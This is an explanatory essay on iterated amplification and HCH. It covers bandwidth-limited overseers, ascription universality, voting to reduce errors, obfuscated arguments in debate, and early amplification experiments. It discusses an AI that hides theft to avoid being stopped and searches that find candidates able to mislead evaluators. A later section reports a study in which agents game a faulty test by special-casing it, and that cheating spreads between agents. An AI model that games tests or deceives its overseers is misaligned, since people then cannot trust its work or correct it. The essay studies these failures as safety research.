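If the set of possible inputs is finite, developers don't need H once the system is running. They could record H's response to every input and use the resulting lookup table instead. At one minute per input, a table for 10⁸ inputs would take about 1.7 million hours, a year's work for around 830 people. That is expensive but possible, and developers could check every entry. A table for 10³⁰ inputs would take 10²² times as long, so they could test only a sample. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, now works on the problem of untested inputs. It tries to estimate a system's behaviour from its internal mechanism, on the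 principle that unseen behaviour should never be assumed to resemble observed behaviour.

Saunders points out that anyone who doubts that a great many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it.

In a milder version, H follows a manual that explains how to respond to each kind of question. H can then use a little judgement, such as recognising a misspelt word and still responding correctly, whereas a table fails unless it has an entry for the misspelling. But when H sees only five words, there is little room for judgement.

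Both versions give up something that had attracted people to iterated amplification, the hope that a system could learn to reason from people, so that researchers wouldn't first have to identify and formally solve every important problem about reasoning. With a table or a manual, whoever writes it must work out explicitly how to reason before training begins. A high-bandwidth overseer could read a summary of a difficult decision and use good sense, but with a low-bandwidth overseer, somebody must work out in advance how workers should weigh the decision in tiny steps. Saunders became more nervous about Christiano's approach once he realised that it relied on low-bandwidth oversight.

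He still thinks high-bandwidth oversight is worth studying. If people can't split tasks into pieces that take 15 minutes, they won't be able to split them into pieces of five words, and if they can, that would be a start towards smaller pieces. He also suggests it as a fallback for limited tasks over a limited time, because the more copies of H there are, the more likely it is that one of them will encounter an attack.

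### What H can no longer do

Fluent translators often know which wording is right without being able to explain why. They learned this from years of working with whole sentences in context, and they can use it only when they see whole sentences. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai (2018) considers what happens if such a translator sees only two or three words at a time. The translator still has the knowledge, but the system can't use it.

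Christiano accepts this loss and describes the resulting H as an impoverished overseer who can respond only to the billion most common queries. He proposes that the system recover the missing skill by consulting human translators or collections of translated text. In a discussion with Wei Dai, he also sketched how workers might translate without the skill, by first working out a sentence's meaning and then expressing it in the other language.

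The example sentence was about undisciplined children in a class who couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds. For each place where the sentence could be split in two, a worker asks what each part could mean and how plausible each meaning is. One split separates "some of the undisciplined children in his class" from the rest. Workers split each part in the same way until they reach single words. Other workers combine the possible meanings and judge which combinations are plausible, looking up similar constructions in a database if necessary.

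The sentence has 20 words, so there are 210 phrases to interpret, counting single words and the whole sentence. Many ways of dividing the sentence produce the same phrase. If a new worker interprets that phrase each time it comes up, the number of questions triples with every extra word, reaching 3¹⁹, or about 1.2 billion, for this sentence. Reusing answers makes the work manageable, but it doesn't guarantee a good reading. Wei Dai chose the sentence because it is ambiguous. It could mean that only some of the undisciplined children were restless, or that the class had some undisciplined children and they were all restless. Christiano's method found the literal meaning first, and he thought it might miss the other without a very large database search or a deliberate search for meanings that people confuse with the literal one.

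Learning from correction is also harder. If a customer sends back a bad translation, developers can adjust all of a neural network's connections slightly towards the right answer. In a tree of workers with a fixed H, somebody has to find which of many tiny judgements was wrong. One suggestion was to work backwards from the corrected sentence, asking at each point how the helpers' replies would have to change. A programmer debugging ordinary translation software can look at a whole phrase and see that it sounds wrong, but nobody in this tree can.

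Wei Dai uses translation mainly as an analogy for a more serious loss. Being helpful, like translating, depends on knowledge that people can't fully put into words. An assistant has to guess what a vague request means, what the user would object to, and when to ask. If H can use this knowledge only on whole requests, limiting H to small inputs produces a system that interprets requests too literally. Learning the knowledge from people outside the system involves the same tradeoff, because long exchanges could expose those people to attacks and short ones would leave out what the system needs.

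In his reply, Christiano distinguishes two kinds of failure. A system told to make money might hack into the user's bank because it doesn't realise that the user would object. He calls this a failure of competence and says it is easy to avoid. It would be much worse if the system hid the theft because it expected that the user would otherwise stop it. Christiano hopes that even an impoverished H can reliably avoid such deception, and that the user can correct the remaining mistakes.

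Whether H can do so depends on how very small questions are worded. One natural way to split up a request is to ask what the user's values are, and then which action is best according to those values. But the second question treats a guess about the values as settled, so the best action might include preventing the user from correcting it. Christiano would rather ask what to do given that these values are the current best guess, which leaves a reason to gather more information. A worker who sees only the original second question can't tell that the values are a guess, so whoever writes the question has to know to say so in the message.

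### The case for small steps

The argument that agents with little bandwidth are nevertheless enough has three premises:

1. With references, workers who each see very little can together carry out any computation.
2. Workers can split up any reasoning that H would endorse into steps of that size.
3. The splitting is affordable.

The first premise holds, as Hubinger showed by simulating a Turing machine with strong HCH. If the original question is also passed as a reference, no copy of H needs to see more than the machine's state and one symbol. Some universal Turing machines have only a few states and symbols, so a small lookup table could replace H.

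A system that can run any program can run a harmful one. Suppose the tape contains an AI that somebody trained without checking its aims. Each worker honestly applies one rule, and a reviewer would approve every step, but the answer depends entirely on the program.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues this point in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He compares the tree of workers to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for answering Chinese messages. The room may produce fluent replies, but the person inside cannot use it to order the food they like. Similarly, H's good intentions can influence only what H understands.

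Christiano agrees that a group of well-meaning agents can act against everyone's wishes. But he argues that harmful aims come from particular kinds of optimisation, such as searching for whatever wins approval. He wants to start with agents that do no such searching and combine them in ways that add none. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise. Workers must reach the answer by splitting up reasoning that they would endorse, not by running a program that happens to produce it.

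### Inventing what no worker understands

Christiano asked for an example of a task that such a system couldn't do, and Yudkowsky proposed inventing Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. In his example, each worker lives for one day, starts out knowing arithmetic, and is clever enough to understand algebra by the end of the day. The workers may not operate a Turing machine that runs a more intelligent AI.

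Training a network means adjusting many numbers to reduce its error. The first derivatives of the error show which way is downhill, and the second derivatives show how the slope changes. The table of all the second derivatives is called the Hessian. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, it has a trillion entries, far too many to work with directly. The method never writes the table out. It needs only the product of the Hessian with some direction v, and can estimate this from the slopes g at two nearby points:

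Hessian × v ≈ (g(x + εv) − g(x)) / ε, where ε is a small number.

Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation as his example because it has no simple everyday metaphor. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he doubts that anyone could explain Hessian-free optimisation well enough for somebody who doesn't understand calculus to use it in an engineering design. He doubts even more that such a person could invent it.

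In the comments, Christiano argued that people can divide up anything they can state formally. A worker can check the subtraction in the formula without knowing what a neural network is. A group could even hold a theory that no member knows in full, if the theory took the form "the unique object satisfying both [A] and [B]" and a different worker was responsible for each condition. On this view, intuition is mostly a faster way to reach conclusions that people could also reach through formal steps.

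That answer seems good for using or checking the method but weaker for inventing it, because somebody first had to see that the product could replace the whole table. Christiano proposes replacing such insights with a search through a great many candidates, which the workers evaluate. In this case, they might generate training methods and keep those that reduce error fastest. But a search powerful enough to find a new method could also find a candidate that misleads the evaluators, so the evaluation has to be secure.

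Yudkowsky has a related worry that it is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Christiano allows the tree that evaluates a candidate program to be far larger than the search that found it. He also hopes that workers can detect a harmful candidate by following its reasoning, because planning sabotage requires some reasoning. This helps only if the workers can divide the work of understanding that reasoning, which is the premise in question.

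The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, famous for reaching results by sudden and unexplained insight, is an example of the same gap between checking and finding. Other mathematicians have proved most of his claims in explicit steps, but the critics who raised the case know of nobody since who has reasoned in his style. Trees of workers could plausibly have checked his results, but his career gives little reason to think they would have known which results to check.

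Christiano suggested settling the disagreement over Yudkowsky's challenge with experiments on simple tasks about which the two had different intuitions. A commenter who supported the approach expected good demonstrations within a year or two. Two years later, the same commenter reported reasonable progress, but it was much slower than expected and on physics problems easier than the original challenge.

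### What the splitting costs

The workers' lifespan matters as much as their number. Christiano asked a sceptical commenter whether 100,000 scientists who each worked for a week, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. The commenter thought this plausible. The group would do about 1,900 times as much work, which allows for a lot of waste. But the commenter doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, even with about 10,000 times as much work. A scientist with a week can spend a day or two learning what the others have found and then add something, but ten minutes is too short for that, so the knowledge has to be in how the group is organised. The commenter called such workers "human transistors" and considered the result unsafe.

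Another commenter worried about problems in which every part affects every other. If the notes take a week to absorb, each one-week scientist will have no time left to contribute after reading them. Christiano proposed spreading the knowledge over many workers instead of having anyone absorb it all, and asked for examples of knowledge that couldn't be spread this way. He acknowledged that it is an open question whether this works.

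Christiano's guess that a tree with ten levels and ten calls per person could get from no calculus to roughly general relativity is the most concrete claim about how many people amplification would need. It directly contradicts Yudkowsky, who doubted that people of below-average intelligence living for one day would ever invent the wheel. But Christiano gave no derivation, and his guess relied on each person having a whole day. If low-bandwidth workers each spend ten seconds on a step, replacing one day of thought takes at least 8,640 of them, and the tree grows from about 1.1 billion workers to nearly ten trillion. Any effort wasted in splitting up the work would increase that number.

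Distillation avoids running this tree in full, but the model still has to learn every intermediate skill, and one of those may be harder to learn than the final task. As an example, Wei Dai noted in 2018 that machine learning could already translate but couldn't yet apply linguistics, which Christiano's method of translating requires. Language models can now discuss grammar fluently, so the example is much weaker today. Christiano conceded the general point and regards it as a restriction on all iterated amplification.

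The third premise is therefore plausible for tasks in which many workers ask the same small questions, such as interpreting phrases. For scientific discovery, it depends on the second premise, because we can't estimate how much work a method of splitting the task would take until someone finds one.

### Ascription universality

If workers can run any program but may not understand what it is doing, a safe scheme needs a stronger property than the ability to run programs. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano proposes one called ascription universality. Roughly, a question-answering system has this property if it is at least as well informed about everything as any simpler computation.

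We find out what A believes by asking it. C may not answer questions, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. If C is a chess program, we can watch its moves, assume it is trying to win, and conclude it believes a certain line of play favours black. A's answers have to be at least as good as the beliefs that any such method ascribes to C.

Comparing the two sets of beliefs takes some care. Even a much better informed system will sometimes be further from the truth on a particular question, through bad luck. Christiano therefore makes the comparison from some point of view, such as our own. Let E₀ be our expectations, E₁ those of A, and E₂ those ascribed to C. A's beliefs dominate C's, from our point of view, if

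E₀[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E₀[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. Suppose that X is the probability that a plan will harm the user, and Φ tells us that A puts it at about 30% and C at about 1%. The equation requires us to expect about 30%, because A has already taken into account everything useful that C knows. A is ascription universal if this holds for every C. No fixed system could manage that, so A may use more resources for a more complex C, ideally only slightly more than C itself uses.

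One of Christiano's examples shows how this differs from running a program. Suppose C predicts what will happen in a room with two people, Alice and Bob, by simulating every atom in it. A tree of workers can carry out the simulation step by step and get the same positions for the atoms. But the workers can't tell from the positions alone whether Alice is angry with Bob. They also need to find out how facts about atoms correspond to facts about people. Until they do, they may have reproduced information from C that they can't use.

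If amplification produced an ascription-universal overseer, this would answer much of Yudkowsky's objection. The overseer would have all the information that the model in training had, so we would not expect the model to have a plan whose dangers the overseer missed. When the model chose the action the overseer rated highest, we would have no better information on which to base a disagreement. Ascription universality would also suggest that amplification can match other methods, since the workers could understand any useful reasoning those methods produce. But it wouldn't guarantee that distillation copies the overseer accurately.

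Christiano assumes that HCH can dominate a computation with only a modestly larger budget, but nobody has shown this. A theorem-proving AI that reasoned like Ramanujan would be a hard case, because the workers might have to reverse-engineer its methods before they could follow its reasoning. That could require far more work than running the AI, and perhaps new theories about why its methods succeed.

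Christiano points out a further difficulty with limiting bandwidth. He doesn't expect HCH to be universal if H may receive arbitrarily complex inputs, because some would make H behave badly. But if H sees only small inputs, the system can't use what H knows only from whole sentences or whole situations. From our point of view, the system is then less well informed than we are, so it doesn't meet the definition of universality. Christiano suggests judging it from an impoverished point of view that leaves out the same knowledge, which he thinks is probably all right. We would then have to decide whether that point of view is good enough to rely on, and we couldn't use it to decide, because it leaves out the knowledge whose loss we need to assess.

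## How errors and bad behaviour spread through delegated work

People and models sometimes make mistakes even on harmless questions, so a large tree of calls will contain some wrong replies. Suppose a task takes 10,000 calls, each call fails with probability 0.1%, and a single wrong reply spoils the final answer. The chance that every call succeeds is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.005%.

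Repetition helps enormously if the failures are independent. If three copies answer every question and the majority wins, a call goes wrong only when at least two copies fail, which happens about three times in a million. The whole task then succeeds about 97% of the time. The table also covers the billion-call tree from the first section. It assumes the worst case, in which all the copies that fail give the same wrong answer:

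| Copies per call | Chance that the majority is wrong | All of 10,000 calls right | All of 1,111,111,111 calls right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | Practically zero |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 97% | Practically zero |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 99.99% | 0.0015% |
| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | Over 99.9999% | 96% |

The single-copy figures overstate the risk of failure for some tasks. As Ought points out, a wrong reply in the middle of the tree does damage only if the workers who use it aren't careful enough. If callers caught and repaired nine wrong replies in ten, 10,000 calls with one copy each would succeed about 37% of the time. But workers also make mistakes that no caller can see in a reply, such as splitting a question badly or failing to say how far others can rely on the answer.

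### Reliability amplification

Christiano defines reliability amplification as using an agent that usually behaves well to build a system that behaves well significantly more often. It addresses random failures, while security amplification addresses inputs that make H fail. In his model, an agent follows a good policy with probability 1 − ε and acts like an adversary with probability ε.

Ordinary amplification makes an agent less reliable, so the training loop needs a way to counter this. If H depends on ten copies that each fail 1% of the time, the combination fails about 10% of the time. After a few more rounds, it would almost always fail.

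His remedy is to have three agents vote. They talk for a while, and each proposes an action. Each then approves whichever proposals it finds acceptable, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. If two good agents can always outvote a bad one, and a round of amplification multiplies the failure rate ε by ten, the failure rate after the vote is about 3 × (10ε)², or 300ε². This is an improvement only if ε is below 1 in 300. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time improves to 0.03% after one round and about 0.003% after two, but one that fails 1% of the time gets worse, reaching about 3% after one round.

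Voting is harder when a question has many good answers. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one, with each agent choosing at random. Three good agents will usually choose three different answers, and if they can't recognise one another's answers as good, the vote can't reduce the failure rate below 1%. In work with several steps, if the group follows one agent's plan and that agent later fails, the others can continue only if they share the plan. Discussion also takes time away from the task, so the agents become more reliable but less capable. Christiano thought it plausible, but not certain, that the rest of the scheme would more than make up for the lost capability.

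The vote also requires agents of similar ability, because a much cleverer bad agent could persuade the two good ones. Copies of one model meet this requirement easily, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the 0.1% error rate comes from ten questions in 10,000 that mislead every copy every time. The majority then gets all ten wrong, however many copies vote. Voting can even increase errors, as a reader of Christiano's proposal noticed. If each copy gets a question wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three gets it wrong about 65% of the time.

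### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution usually failed beyond five or six disks.

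The researchers used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, for every move. Each call received the previous move, the current positions of the disks and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. Each call passed its move and the new positions to the next, forming a chain like Ought's workers in sequence, with notes that never grew longer.

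For each move, the system collected answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes, with k set to 3. If a single answer is correct with probability p, and all wrong answers agree, the correct answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The model's error rate was around 1 in 1,000. At exactly that rate, a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of getting all the moves right, and a lead of three about 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer tasks need only slightly more votes per move.

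Small steps matter because two calls count as votes for the same answer only if their whole answers match. If each move has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, a call that makes 10,000 moves will rarely get them all right, and two calls that go wrong will rarely make the same mistakes. By the researchers' formula, giving each call 10,000 moves would cost about 15,000 times as much as giving it one.

The system got every move right. It also discarded answers that broke the required format or exceeded 750 tokens, without trying to repair them. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, usually because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular.

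Errors were nearly independent. When the researchers ran the same 10,000 sampled moves twice, no move was wrong both times. In the full run, however, when they kept the long and badly formatted answers, they found more moves with two wrong first votes than chance would explain. Discarding those answers removed much of the excess, but move 10,241 still needed 18 votes. In two of the wrong answers, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, so it thought disk 14 was on top instead of disk 2 and put disk 13 there. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that one unlucky wording doesn't mislead every copy.

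This experiment is good evidence that voting can make the execution of a very long plan reliable, but it tests only execution. Every prompt included the strategy, so the model never had to decide how to split a problem, which is H's main job. Each position also has a single correct next move. On an open question, two good answers in different words would count as votes for different answers unless there was a way to detect that they meant the same thing.

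In a smaller experiment by the same researchers, agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems and combine the results, and other agents voted on the proposals. The system then handled each part the same way, up to a fixed depth of five. With enough votes, it solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is recursive delegation with error correction at every stage, including the splitting. However, there are well-known ways to split a multiplication, and nobody disputes what counts as the right answer.

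### Finding the call that went wrong

The translation example raised the problem of credit assignment, or finding which call made a final answer wrong. In neural networks, backpropagation solves this problem by calculating backwards from the error to each connection.

A tree of workers has no such calculation available. Ought's workers split 351 × 5019 into 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and a final addition. Suppose the answer is 100 too low. The mistake could be in either product or in the addition, and adding 100 to any of the three results would correct the total. In this case, a worker can find the mistake by redoing the arithmetic.

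Errors are harder to trace in Wei Dai's example of an ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children. One large group of workers judges how likely the first meaning is, and another does the same for the second. If the system picks the wrong meaning, the mistake may be anywhere in either group, and no worker has seen enough of the sentence to find it.

In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, Saunders suggested working backwards from a corrected translation, much as backpropagation does. A single pass visits each call once, so it takes roughly as much work as the original computation.

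Wei Dai objected that the caller may be at fault rather than any helper, and that any of several changes might repair the result. Saunders suggested adjusting everything a little and repeating, as backpropagation does. But nobody can adjust a yes-or-no answer a little, and trying combinations soon becomes impractical, since twenty suspect replies with two possible versions each give over a million combinations.

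Since H is fixed, the system also needs something it can change. In Saunders's example, a worker looks up a vase in a database and finds nothing, and the system breaks the vase. The system then adds to the database that vases are breakable, so the same lookup leads to a more careful decision next time. This works only if the task included a lookup at that point. Wei Dai also asked what happens if H lacks an entire concept, such as implicature (what a speaker suggests without stating). Every copy of H lacks it too, so more votes or better error tracing wouldn't supply it.

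Christiano did not expect to use such a mechanism. He would add the failed case to a store of experience and rely on the workers to make good decisions from it. He aimed to make fewer mistakes than a system trained by trial and error, rather than to correct mistakes in the same way. He called searching for trees that score well "scary business" because it brings back the usual dangers of machine learning, but he accepted that some trial and error is unavoidable.

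His approach doesn't require identifying which call caused a failure. But it assumes that workers can recognise when an old failure is relevant to a new question, and a worker who sees only five words of the new question may not be able to. Distillation also hides the intermediate work, because M gives in one step an answer that once took a whole tree of calls. To investigate a suspect answer, developers would have to ask H to work it out again with helpers, and repeat this at every layer below.

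### Inspecting the whole computation

Sometimes each worker does something sensible with what they can see, but the results don't combine into a good answer, and nobody sees enough to notice. For such cases, Ought proposes a command called "reflect", which turns the entire tree of workspaces into data and gives H a reference to it. H can then start new agents to examine the tree piece by piece.

In Ought's examples, H asks how much of the budget went on each kind of operation, and whether any worker explicitly searched through more than a million possibilities. The second question matters because Christiano expects harmful aims to come from particular kinds of search. The data can also include the workspaces above H, so a helper who doesn't know whether to give an area in square metres can find out what the answer is for without sending a question back up the tree.

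Ought recognises that this is circular. The agents who inspect the tree also see only small pieces of it, and reasoning about a large computation in small pieces is probably hard for the same reasons as the original problem. The workers may not be able to inspect the tree well until they have fixed the problems with splitting up work that the inspection is meant to help them fix.

The circularity is less serious for questions that workers can answer by combining results from separate parts. For example, they can add up the budget used in each branch, or look for large searches one workspace at a time. It is more serious when they have to decide whether a long argument is sound, because that may depend on how distant parts fit together. Inspectors also make mistakes. If an agent checks each of 10,000 calls and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them, H will have to deal with about ten false alarms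 as well as any real ones.

### Flaws that no single step reveals

Some arguments are wrong even though every step would pass inspection. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no fix for this "obfuscated arguments" problem and thought it might limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

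As an earlier section explained, an argument may have 1,000 steps, one of which is false, with neither debater able to find it. Each step considered alone is reasonably judged 99.9% likely to be true, so a reviewer who approves steps one at a time will probably approve them all. Majority voting doesn't help, because every copy of the reviewer reaches the same reasonable judgement. This could happen in an amplification tree even if every worker is honest. If H searches through many arguments and keeps those whose steps all look good, one of them may have a false conclusion and a flaw that nobody can find.

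*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes who has to find the mistake. A prover, Alice, divides her claim into smaller claims. An estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If Alice can't find an error in Bob's probabilities, Bob wins.

Bob no longer has to find the false step. He can give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% probability of being true, and Alice can't show that any of these figures is wrong, because she doesn't know which step is false either. At those probabilities, the expected number of false steps is one, so the argument does little to support its conclusion.

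The same tactic can defeat an honest Alice. Suppose all 1,000 steps are true. Bob's figure of 99.9% is then only slightly too low for each step, so Alice gains almost nothing by disputing any one of them, but the combined doubt still defeats her argument. The protocol therefore relies on the stability condition, which requires an honest Alice to find an argument that still holds when there are small doubts about its steps.

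When Alice has written a large program, for example, she can provide many reliable tests. Bob may doubt any single test, but together they still make it likely that the program works. Alice needs only one stable way to divide the claim. A contract that one bad clause can void remains difficult, because small doubts about the clauses add up.

Stability matters for usefulness rather than safety. Without it, an honest Bob can still defeat false arguments on average, using compute comparable to Alice's, but the protocol will also reject some true ones. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint by defining stability in terms of the probability of each smaller claim taken by itself, instead of conditional probabilities. The proof constructs Bob's strategy after Alice's is already set, but in real training both models would be changing.

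An ordinary amplification tree has no Alice to dispute bad estimates, but its helpers could still return a probability with each answer. A caller who receives 1,000 answers, each marked 99.9% likely, can work out that one of them is probably wrong, which they couldn't do if the helpers returned only "true".

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Mistakes can spread through the answers that depend on them, and agents that can see one another's work can also copy bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this copying in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

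The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited code written to pass particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer it expected. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. The record usually included automatic labels, "accepted" for code that passed the visible tests and "rejected" for the rest.

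Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. These are some of its results, which come from separate experiments and so are only roughly comparable:

| What the agent saw | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
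| A cheat after review by an AI that rejected nearly all cheats | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

In new teams with an empty record, where agents had no example of cheating to follow, 33% cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it.

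Agents seem to treat the label "accepted" as permission, since changing only the label on a cheat changed how many agents copied it. The cheat also shows agents a method that works, which may be why many copied it even after a rejection. A reviewer can catch almost every cheat and still not stop cheating from spreading. Vaid's AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated.

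To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the previous work of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. When the honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The task also mattered, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

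Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so how models compare may depend on the setting. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results show that cheating can spread easily among agents, but not how often it starts in ordinary use.

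### Open channels and badly behaved organisations

In weak HCH, a cheat in one branch can reach another only if a caller passes it on. In strong HCH, it can also spread through references to agents and work in other branches, and through further questions to an agent that has already seen it.

One of Vaid's comparisons bears on that last difference. Agents solved one problem, with a record that either showed an accepted cheat or was empty, and then a second problem with an empty record. When both problems were in a single conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen the cheat went on to cheat on the second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so starting a new copy removed most of the effect. This favours weak HCH's rule of using a fresh copy for each question, although the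 rule also discards useful knowledge.

Meyerson and colleagues similarly argue that running separate agents on tiny tasks makes it harder for them to collude. But closing every channel between agents would also block warnings. In teams with one unlabelled cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A tree could keep this benefit if any helper could report a problem to its caller, and the caller passed on the warning but not the cheat. References make this easier, because workers who only need a result don't have to see how someone else produced it. Vaid also suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether removing a rejected cheat from the record would stop the spread.

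Bad behaviour can also spread through distillation to every later copy of the model. If H accepts a cheat as a good answer, the cheat becomes a training example for the next model. Vaid didn't test whether training on an accepted cheat causes lasting bad behaviour, but cites earlier work in which cheating learned on some training tasks carried over to others.

Critics of Christiano's approach have long worried that a bureaucracy of well-behaved agents might behave badly as a whole, and he accepts that this is possible. He hopes to show by induction that each round preserves good aims, though he says this argument isn't trivial. Vaid's agents partly illustrate the worry, since a model that seldom cheated alone cheated in nearly every case once it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Their cheating is easier to detect than a flaw in an obfuscated argument, though, because each cheating agent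 broke an explicit rule and a reviewer who read its code could usually tell.

The results weaken the starting point of the induction, which requires a model that behaves well on the messages it will receive inside the tree. Tests of the model working alone can't establish this. A developer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone would have measured a cheating rate of 7%, and would have found the 94% rate only by showing the model other agents' accepted work.

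## Experiments on amplification with people and trained models

These concerns all presuppose that splitting up a task works. Between 2018 and 2023, OpenAI and Ought tested this on algorithmic puzzles, reading questions, film reviews, novels and medical papers.

### Five algorithmic puzzles

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues trained models on five kinds of puzzle. In each one, M received a large set of facts, called the context, and had to answer questions about it:

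- Permutation powering: the context is a way of shuffling 64 items, and M says where an item ends up after as many as 63 shuffles.
- Sequential assignments: the context defines 64 variables, most of them in terms of two earlier ones, and M gives the value of one variable.
- Wildcard search: the context assigns −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six binary digits, and M adds up the values of all strings that fit a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*.
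- Union find: the context is a set of separate trees with 64 points in total and one labelled point in each tree, and M gives the label that belongs to a point's tree.
- Shortest path: the context is a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links, and M gives the smallest number of links that lead from one point to another.

A short program played the part of H. It never saw the whole context, but it could ask a few primitive questions, such as whether a link leads from x to y, and get a correct answer immediately. It put all other subquestions to M. Four processes ran at the same time:

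1. H answered questions with M's help, and the system recorded every subquestion and reply.
2. The model that imitates H, called H′, trained on these records.
3. H′ took H's place and answered many more questions with M's help.
4. M trained on the questions and answers that H′ produced.

The first two processes had to keep running because M's replies kept changing and H′ had to learn how H would react to the new replies. The puzzles began with eight items and grew whenever M reproduced at least 85% of its training answers.

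### Finding the shortest path

For the shortest-path puzzle, H had a procedure for each of two questions. The first was "What is the distance from x to y?"

1. H checks for a link from x to y. If there is one, the answer is 1.
2. Otherwise, H asks M for the first point on the path from x to y, and calls the reply z.
3. H checks for a link from x to z. If there is none, H returns "?" to show that the attempt failed.
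4. H asks M for the distance from z to y, adds 1 and returns the result.

The second question is "What is the first point on the path from x to y?"

1. H asks M this same question and calls the reply z.
2. H gets another candidate, w, either by asking M again or by taking a random neighbour of x.
3. H checks whether x has a link to each candidate. If only one passes, H returns it. If neither does, H returns a random neighbour of x.
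4. If both pass, H asks M how far each one is from y and returns the closer. (The published procedure has z instead of y here, evidently by mistake.)

Suppose A has links to B and C, B has a link to D, and C leads to D only through E. The shortest path from A to D goes through B. At first M's replies are random, so H usually returns B or C at random, and M learns to name one of A's neighbours. M also learns that B is at distance 1 from D, since H can see that link directly. The next time H chooses between B and C, M's distances favour B, and H returns it. Once M has learned this answer, H can work out that D is two links from A.

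In the second procedure, H passes its own question to M unchanged, which can leave HCH without a definite answer, as readers of Christiano's post pointed out. It works here because H compares M's answer with another answer and keeps the better one. This is closer to gradual improvement than to splitting a problem into parts. Permutation powering splits the problem in a more familiar way. To find where an item ends up after 20 shuffles, H asks M where it goes after ten, then where an item in that position goes after ten more.

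### What the puzzles tested

M learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers. In the worst case, amplification needed somewhat more training steps, and it used about twice as much computation per question. But it called on H only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, with the fewest calls for sequential assignments and the most for shortest path, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

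The agents could exchange only short strings of symbols. M answered each question separately, and messages could not contain references to agents or to newly created data. However, every copy of M had the context, so H could name a point without listing its links. Names could therefore partly replace references, but only for facts that M had from the start.

These results show that the training loop can work without an outside score. They don't show whether people can split a real problem into subquestions, because the people who wrote H already knew how to solve the puzzles. Those people also chose training questions that included every subquestion H would ask. Language models have since done some of the splitting, as in the six-digit multiplications in the previous section, but multiplication also has a known method.

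### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay in which volunteers solved programming problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that need both an idea and working code. Each player worked for ten minutes, then left the code and a shared document for a new player. Goldhaber and Evans estimated in *solving math problems by relay* that one of these players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone.

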